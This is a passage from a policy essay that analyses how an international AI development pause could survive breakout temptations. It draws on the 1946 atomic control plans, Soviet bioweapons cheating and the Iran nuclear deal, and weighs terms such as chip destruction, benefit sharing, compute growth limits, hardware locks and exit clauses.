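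### A plan for an atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for a negotiated AI monopoly is an American plan from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors.

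The consultants first looked for a way to inspect national atomic programmes, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and could not look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Each country's suspicion of the others would also give it a strong reason to start a secret programme.

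A monopoly makes inspection easier because the activity itself becomes illegal, whatever its purpose. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the agreement. MIRI's ceiling on training runs would work the same way. Inspectors could stop a run above the ceiling without first establishing whether the company wanted a better translation tool or a decisive lead.

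### How the plan would have given warning of a seizure

The authority's plants would have been in countries that might seize them. The consultants did not expect to prevent this by force, and thought any United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They wanted instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and could take over the plants on theirs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* estimated that the violator would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

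The consultants wanted to lengthen the warning by keeping stockpiles small and "denaturing" bomb material, which meant mixing in another form of the same element. A violator would need a special plant to separate the two. Twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, soon warned against relying too much on denaturing. They estimated in a press release (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946) that building such a plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years. But a country that had already built one in secret might need only months, so a covert project could make a later seizure much more dangerous.

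The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less with secret preparation. Spreading the plants among countries would therefore have let every host build a bomb sooner, in exchange for the assurance that other hosts could do the same.

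Secret preparation would have weakened that assurance. If a violator had prepared well enough to produce bombs six months after the seizure, while the others needed 12 months from the day they took over their own plants, it would have been the only country making bombs for six months.

### Why the plan failed

Baruch also wanted to deny the great powers a veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that kept the veto and required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes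 it as a dead letter by early 1947.

One obstacle to Baruch's plan was the order of concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would surrender its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secret research and its unknown uranium reserves, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The consultants had assured Washington that it would be in a favourable position even if the plan collapsed during the transition, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse.

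Inspection was another obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement has to make each side's weapons visible enough to prove compliance, but not so visible that the other side can exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was true in 1946. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have had to find Soviet mines and plants, which the United States could then have bombed.

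Gan's model of an AI agreement includes what members spend on monitoring but not the harm from what inspections might expose. At the start of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 to each country after that spending, compared with 1.0 for a race. If inspections also revealed military secrets or weaknesses, and this reduced the value of cooperation to a country by more than 0.64, that country would refuse to sign, even though the inspections could deter cheating.

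Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up that bomb, and thought Stalin knew that President Truman would not give up his. Many American officials saw little urgency because they expected to stay ahead for years. The Soviet Union surprised most American intelligence and military planners by testing its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the consultants' report.

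Nobody ever joined the 1946 plan, so it is little evidence of whether members would have been more tempted to cheat as the years passed. It does suggest that a country with a large lead and a rival determined to eliminate that lead may never reach the stage where the temptation to cheat late in an agreement matters.

### What happens after a violation is detected?

In January 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government from violating an agreement only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) explains that Iklé distinguished between restoring the situation that would have existed without an agreement and punishing the violator beyond that.

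The threat of returning to the open race, the punishment in Gan's model, is weak because it restores roughly the situation that would have existed without an agreement. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The threat deters cheating only to the extent that the violator prefers compliance to a race. A government that considered the two equally good would gain from cheating even if inspectors had a 99% chance of catching it in time, provided the covert project cost little.

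Iklé thought the injured countries could do more than restore the old situation only if they were willing to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. He doubted that they would sustain the effort, because a government might not want to jeopardise its other policies over a breach it could no longer undo, and people around the world would soon forget it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme confirmed much of this pessimism. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing and producing such weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that used vaccine and drug research as cover for developing weapons.

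In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980 but could not inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Roberts notes that the United States, Britain and Russia then set up a joint process to bring Russia into full compliance, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the other two.

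This record is a reason not to count on informants. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed about 30,000 people. If they had leaked independently, the programme would have had even odds of staying secret only if each person's chance of exposing it was no more than about one in 43,000. But they did not act independently, because they lived under the same secret police and many knew only their own part of the work. A government with similar control over its engineers might be able to hide a large AI project for much longer than the size of its staff would suggest.

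Suspicion explains Moscow's cheating better than the argument that temptation grows as a decisive weapon gets closer. Moscow cheated from the start, and its programme never came close to making it dominant over a nuclear-armed rival. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed it continued in secret.

### The Iran deal and Washington's one-year target

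In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with six world powers that limited its equipment and uranium. American officials judged the deal largely by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, although the text set no limit on breakout time. Building a usable weapon would take longer. The officials estimated breakout time before the deal at two to three months, and wanted the limits to extend it to at least a year for ten years. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and gave up 98% of its enriched uranium.

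Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium mattered because most of the enrichment work comes early. Raising natural uranium to 4% takes more than two thirds of the effort needed to reach the 90% used in weapons, and raising it to 20% takes about nine tenths. Gan's takeoff is also slowest early on, with the first half of the capability scale taking 15 of the 18 months. Letting Iran stockpile 20% uranium would have been like pausing AI just short of decisive capability. The deal instead capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms.

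Even supporters of the Iran nuclear deal expected its protection to wear off. President Obama said in an April 2015 interview that by years 13 to 15, better centrifuges could have cut the breakout time almost to zero.

The deal did not last long enough to test this. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. From July 2019, Iran exceeded the limits one by one, mostly in the open. It began enriching to 60% in April 2021, and in July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

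By early 2022, American officials reportedly expected that a revived Iran nuclear deal would give them less than a year of warning before a breakout, less than the original deal had given, because Iran's engineers had learned to build and run better centrifuges. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty after a breach, since restoring its limits would not erase what the violator had learned.

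Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The attacks damaged the plants, but Iran then restricted inspectors' access, which left the outside world knowing less about the stockpile. The United Nations reimposed sanctions in September, but at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify what had happened to the uranium.

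Iran's behaviour suggests that being close to a bomb is not enough to cause a breakout. For more than two years before the attacks, Iran was thought to be weeks or less from having enough material for a bomb, yet American intelligence still judged in March 2025 that it was not building one. Iran may have feared an attack, or valued the threat more than the weapon. It also knew that one bomb would not make it dominant, so a state close to decisive AI would have more to gain from breaking out.

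### When power could shift too quickly for a deal

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that even complete nuclear disarmament would leave states permanently prepared for breakout. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he imagined the United States, Russia, China and others keeping plans to rebuild their bombs at short notice and to attack rivals that were rebuilding theirs. Any serious crisis could start a race in which the first country to finish a few weapons could coerce or attack the others. An AI halt would be similar if its members kept chips and engineers ready to resume development, although that readiness would also make their threat to restart believable.

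The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why promises may fail to calm such a crisis. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now. The rising state can avoid this by making concessions in advance, but only if power shifts slowly enough.

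Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year. The winner of a war would take all the benefits, but the war would destroy a fifth of them. Both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning now, which will fall to 40%. The table shows how much that state would need this year to be willing to wait rather than fight now.

| How its chance of winning falls | Value of fighting now | Value today of fighting next year | Share it needs this year |
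|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 40% in one year | 480 | 288 | 192 |
| By five points a year for four years | 480 | 396 | 84 |

The rising state has only 100 to give this year, so it cannot offer its rival enough to prevent a war if the whole shift in power happens at once. If the same shift takes four years, it can offer 84 in the first year and smaller shares after that. A fast takeoff could therefore make war more likely even if inspectors saw everything, because neither side could make a large enough concession in time.

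Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that large shifts in power often come from decisions to arm, which other states can try to prevent. If a rival could see a state arming and would attack before it finished, the state would have no reason to start. War is more likely when the rival cannot see clearly, because the state may gamble on a secret programme and the rival may attack one that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. The invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

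The larger the possible shift, the less evidence a government needs before it attacks. If a government would lose 2 by attacking and 8 if a rival's project succeeded, attacking is worthwhile once it thinks the chance that the project exists is above 25%. If it would lose 40 from the project's success, the threshold is only 5%. Threats to sabotage AI projects would carry the same risk of a mistaken attack.

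### Where AI differs from the bomb

Rivals could still retaliate against a country that had just built its first atomic bomb. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that its shrunken postwar army could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion. Stalin could therefore reject the Baruch Plan and rely on his large army while building a bomb. A government facing a rival with decisive AI might have no other forces it could rely on while it caught up, which would give it a stronger reason to cheat or attack before the rival gained that capability.

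Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. Rivals can then accept an imperfect agreement, because hiding a few warheads changes little. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If there is none, a small violation could keep growing in importance. But if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Fearon expects, nuclear powers could still tolerate small AI violations.

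The higher stakes might make AI agreements easier to enforce in one respect. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states cared little about Iraq. A member close to decisive AI would threaten every other member, so fewer of them could dismiss a breach as someone else's problem. The other members would still have to believe the evidence of a breach. Roberts recalled that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and that this failure damaged America's credibility in later disputes.

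Atomic bombs also have a clearer physical bottleneck than AI does. The consultants of 1946 thought control was possible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and said it would be vastly harder if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they have many harmless uses, and better algorithms could reduce the number a violator needs. Producing weapons-grade uranium also takes deliberate effort, while AI researchers may discover a dangerous training method when working on something else.

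Even uranium was harder to control than it seemed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and could not exploit it quickly without a revolution in extraction. The United States was also secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade deposits. The Soviet Union still found enough uranium for a bomb by 1949. A shortage of chips might likewise hold back a determined government for less time than its rivals expect.

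## Which terms of an agreement would make breakout pay less?

The most reliable terms are probably those that slow the growth of computing power and give members benefits they would lose by cheating. They don't depend on any government carrying out a frightening threat. Terms that would destroy or disable a violator's chips might deter cheating more strongly, but they also give members new reasons to strike first.

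### Destroying the chips if the deal collapses

Under Plan A, the world would build most of its AI chips after the agreement began, so if the agreement collapsed, the takeoff could be much faster than the one it had postponed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff about five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. If research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the same takeoff would take five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

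Plan A is therefore designed to make the build-up reversible through "mutually assured compute destruction". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes two methods. A rival could hold shutdown switches for a country's new chips, or the country could build its new data centres abroad, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would keep only an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

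The 1946 plan for atomic energy spread plants among countries so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could respond. Plan A instead puts each country's chips within its rival's reach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the scenario team, explains that the United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia, so it would destroy them as it left. If the sites were further from China, the United States and China might fight over them, one might seize and keep them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

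The payoff from a breakout (T) would be lower for a member that uses its declared chips if the rival could destroy them before the takeoff finished. The rival would have to detect the breach quickly, destroy the chips before the violator could defend them, and be willing to go through with it. If each step had an independent 70% chance of success, all three would succeed 34% of the time. That would be just enough to deter a breakout under Gan's payoffs, which require a 32% chance of stopping it. By 2040, however, the rival might have only hours to do this. The violator could also copy its new model and methods to another site before losing the chips.

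Forethought worries most about whether the rival would follow through on destroying the violator's chips. The violator could destroy the rival's chips in return, so the fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would stop the rival from punishing a breach. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By then, the factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

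China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach. In 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the cold-storage reserves and China only 8%. Punishing the breach would collapse the agreement and increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. An American government that regretted letting China catch up might even welcome the collapse.

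A shutdown switch also gives each government a reason to strike first. A government planning a breakout would want to disable its rival's chips before the rival could respond, and the rival, expecting this, might use its own switch first. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a 1% annual chance of a false alarm would add up to about a 10% chance over ten years of destroying much of the economy by mistake. Removing human approval would also conflict with the pledge Trump and Xi reportedly made in November to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

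The arrangement gets harder with three powers. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European breakout, and China and Europe could also break out together. Destroying declared chips also wouldn't stop a covert project that used hidden ones. If the reserves matched the world's stock before the deal, destroying everything built since would cut the other members' advantage over that project by a factor of 100 in 2033 and 10,000 in 2040.

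### Benefits that a violator would lose

An agreement can also make cheating less attractive by raising the payoff from mutual compliance (C). MIRI's draft would let people keep using current AI, and a joint authority could go further by giving every member access to its newest models. Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that secure chips could let other states use a leader's model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could also make this access irrevocable.

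Irrevocable access would reassure weaker members but would do little to deter them from cheating. The table adds a benefit worth 0.2 to Gan's baseline payoffs and varies who receives it.

| Who receives the extra benefit | Critical window (months) | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline) | 6.9 | 19 |
| Only members that comply together | 4.1 | 32, where the model stops |
| Those members and a successful violator | 5.5 | 25 |
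| Everyone, even after a race begins | 6.9 | 19 |

A benefit that members keep whatever they do has no effect on whether they cheat. If the authority can withdraw the benefit, the agreement lasts much longer, but whoever controls the authority can also use that power in unrelated disputes. The members could reduce this danger by requiring several of them to approve any withdrawal, although this would slow the punishment.

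Matched safety research is another benefit of complying. Gan assumes that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and that inspectors check both the research and the pause. In the takeoff scenario, the matched research reduces the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the 10% risk assumed in the agreement game lowers that risk to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. The critical window then shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months, so cooperation can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

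Each further percentage point cut from the risk makes the agreement last about two months longer. Inspecting the safety research would cost money, but the agreement would still last longer than before if the inspections raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%. The more serious problem is that a violator can use what it has learned to make its own breakout safer, which could end cooperation earlier than if the members had not matched their research.

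Some safety measures would be less useful to a violator. The members could ban AI designs that are efficient but hard to supervise, and get the same performance from safer designs by using more chips. A small covert project would not have enough chips to do this, so it would have to accept more risk. But Forethought points out that as banned techniques accumulate, a violator could use them to become much more capable almost at once.

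### Slowing the growth of chips

Limiting the growth of computing power would lengthen the response window without requiring threats. The table applies Gan's formula for two equally capable countries, assuming that a 12-month lead is decisive and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate after a breach.

| Time for computing power to double | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 |
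| 9 months | 17 |
| 12 months | 22 |
| 24 months | 41, if the pause lasts that long |
| No growth | No limit |

With no growth, the window stays at 12 months, above the critical 6.89 months. However, the members would give up much of the economic benefit of new chips, and their advantage over existing covert projects would stop growing.

Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. One safety drawback is that smaller models might need a more efficient form of reasoning that people cannot read, whereas developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text. Another drawback is that better software could leak to a covert project. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but points out that members could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade one another to destroy chips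 they had come to rely on.

Members could also lengthen the window by making it harder to copy the leader's work. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying raises the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. Under Plan A, nearly all AI research would be published, which would make copying easier. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that this openness would make many breaches obvious, because outside experts, including researchers at competing companies, could see what each developer was doing and object at once.

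Companies would lose valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* roughly estimates what a covert project and the wider world would each learn under three levels of openness.

| What developers reveal | Share of AI progress a covert project could use | Share of safety-relevant information the wider world gets |
|---|---|---|
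| Nearly all research | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered reports from isolated auditors | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The middle option may work best if members fear breakout more than other risks, provided they trust the auditors. Publishing everything also reveals breaches only at declared sites, so members would still need to search for hidden chips.

If computing power keeps growing, the agreement needs detection deadlines that tighten over time. With Gan's baseline payoffs and a leader that needs two months to restart its development, inspectors could take an average of 26 months to find a breach at the start, 17 months after one year, and 10 months after two. The members could write this schedule into the agreement when they signed it, so that nobody would later take a request for stricter inspections as an accusation. They would also need to make inspections cheaper, because at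 Gan's baseline cost, inspections would stop being worth the expense within a year.

### Should the chips enforce the rules?

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each AI chip a secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from doing something banned. In one kind of agreement, the chips would only report their activity, so either side could stop complying at once. In the other, every chip would enforce rules that no country could change alone.

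Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that either side can leave at once would probably be more stable than one whose rules are locked into the chips. If one country secretly breaks the locks on its own chips, its rival's chips are still restricted. The rival then needs time to remove its own locks, which gives the violator longer to build a lead. In Gan's model, a two-month delay of this kind shortens the agreement by eight months. If the chips only report their activity, the rival can resume development as soon as it detects the breach.

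Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model. Let C = 1 be the value of keeping the agreement, V the value of winning the race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q the chance that the first country to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Defection does not pay as long as

V × (1 − d) × q < 1.

If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, a country gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74%. Suppose the first defector has a 60% chance of winning when its rival can respond immediately, but an 80% chance when the rival must first unlock its chips. Adding locks would then make a stable agreement unstable. This result depends heavily on the value of winning. If V is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and the agreement is unstable with or without locks.

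The argument fails if a breach lasting only a few hours could be decisive, because a country could finish before its rival responded, even if the rival saw everything. Rules locked into the chips would then be safer because they might prevent the breach from starting. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought such a rapid victory was not particularly plausible. It would become more plausible if chips accumulated under Plan A and a takeoff took only days or hours. An agreement might therefore begin with chips that only report and add locks later, but a single flaw in the locks would be most dangerous at that stage.

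Locked chips also need software updates. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update might expire after about three months unless every major power signed the next one. A country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could then refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would shut down. If a majority could extend the old rules, no single country could cause a shutdown this way. But a country with enough partners might secretly extend old, looser rules for its own data centres after everyone had agreed on stricter ones.

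### Planning the exit

A government that cannot leave an agreement legally may cheat. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends an initial five-year term during which a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the limit on AI training. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

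The members would need conditions for relaxing the limit that nobody could easily manipulate. If they agreed to relax it after several years without a serious AI incident, a country that wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Requiring experts to approve the change would be harder to manipulate this way, but governments might resent giving experts that power.

A fixed end date could weaken compliance before the agreement expires, a problem familiar from cartel theory. Finke expects developers to use the agreement's last years to prepare for a race if they don't think the members will renew it. If every member foresaw this, each would have less reason to comply even before those years. Ending the agreement when certain conditions are met, instead of on a set date, would avoid a known final period, although members might become more tempted to break out as they saw the conditions about to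 be met.

Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, mainly if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. A longer notice period might leave them bound by the limit while the outsider overtook them. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

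North Korea shows how a violator could exploit such a right. It announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many members still do not recognise its departure. In an AI agreement, four months could be several times as long as a takeoff. The notice period would protect the other members only if, until it ended, the departing member still had to comply, inspectors stayed, and the others were allowed to prepare their own laboratories.

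Open collapse may be a bigger danger than a covert project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Its author gives about a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the legal projects or be on course to do so. At a constant rate, the ten-year estimate implies about a 19% chance of failure over three years. If every such failure led to a race, the risk would be slightly above the 16% chance of later collapse that prevents cooperation in Gan's baseline example. Better exit terms could therefore reduce the temptation to cheat by making members more confident that the agreement will last.

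### Sabotage outside the treaty

Governments might attack a dangerous AI project whether or not a treaty allows it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which each state holds back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with its training runs and, if necessary, move on to missile strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

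Delaney gives about a 25% chance that this would delay American AI by at least six months. This figure multiplies the two estimates already mentioned, a 70% chance that China fears losing nearly all its power and a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively, by a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

As with any fast takeoff, China might not notice the project in time, and the two sides might disagree about when it becomes dangerous enough to attack. Delaney answers that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more cautious than it would be if nobody responded. A state could also start with small cyberattacks to show where its limits are. This works better against a large, visible project than against a covert one, since the attacker first has to find the data centre.

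MAIM may work only for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better, AI-enabled surveillance could make secret sabotage increasingly difficult. Rivals might then have to fire missiles at a data centre to stop the project, which could lead to nuclear war. They still think deterrence deserves more study, because even temporary deterrence could hold back AI development.

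A treaty could make sabotage a more believable threat by defining what counts as a breach and giving inspectors access to the evidence. It could also reduce the risk of war. Delaney suggests that states that want MAIM to work could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also avoid the strongest computer security, so that rivals could see what they were doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weaker security would make it easier for a covert project to steal the authority's models.
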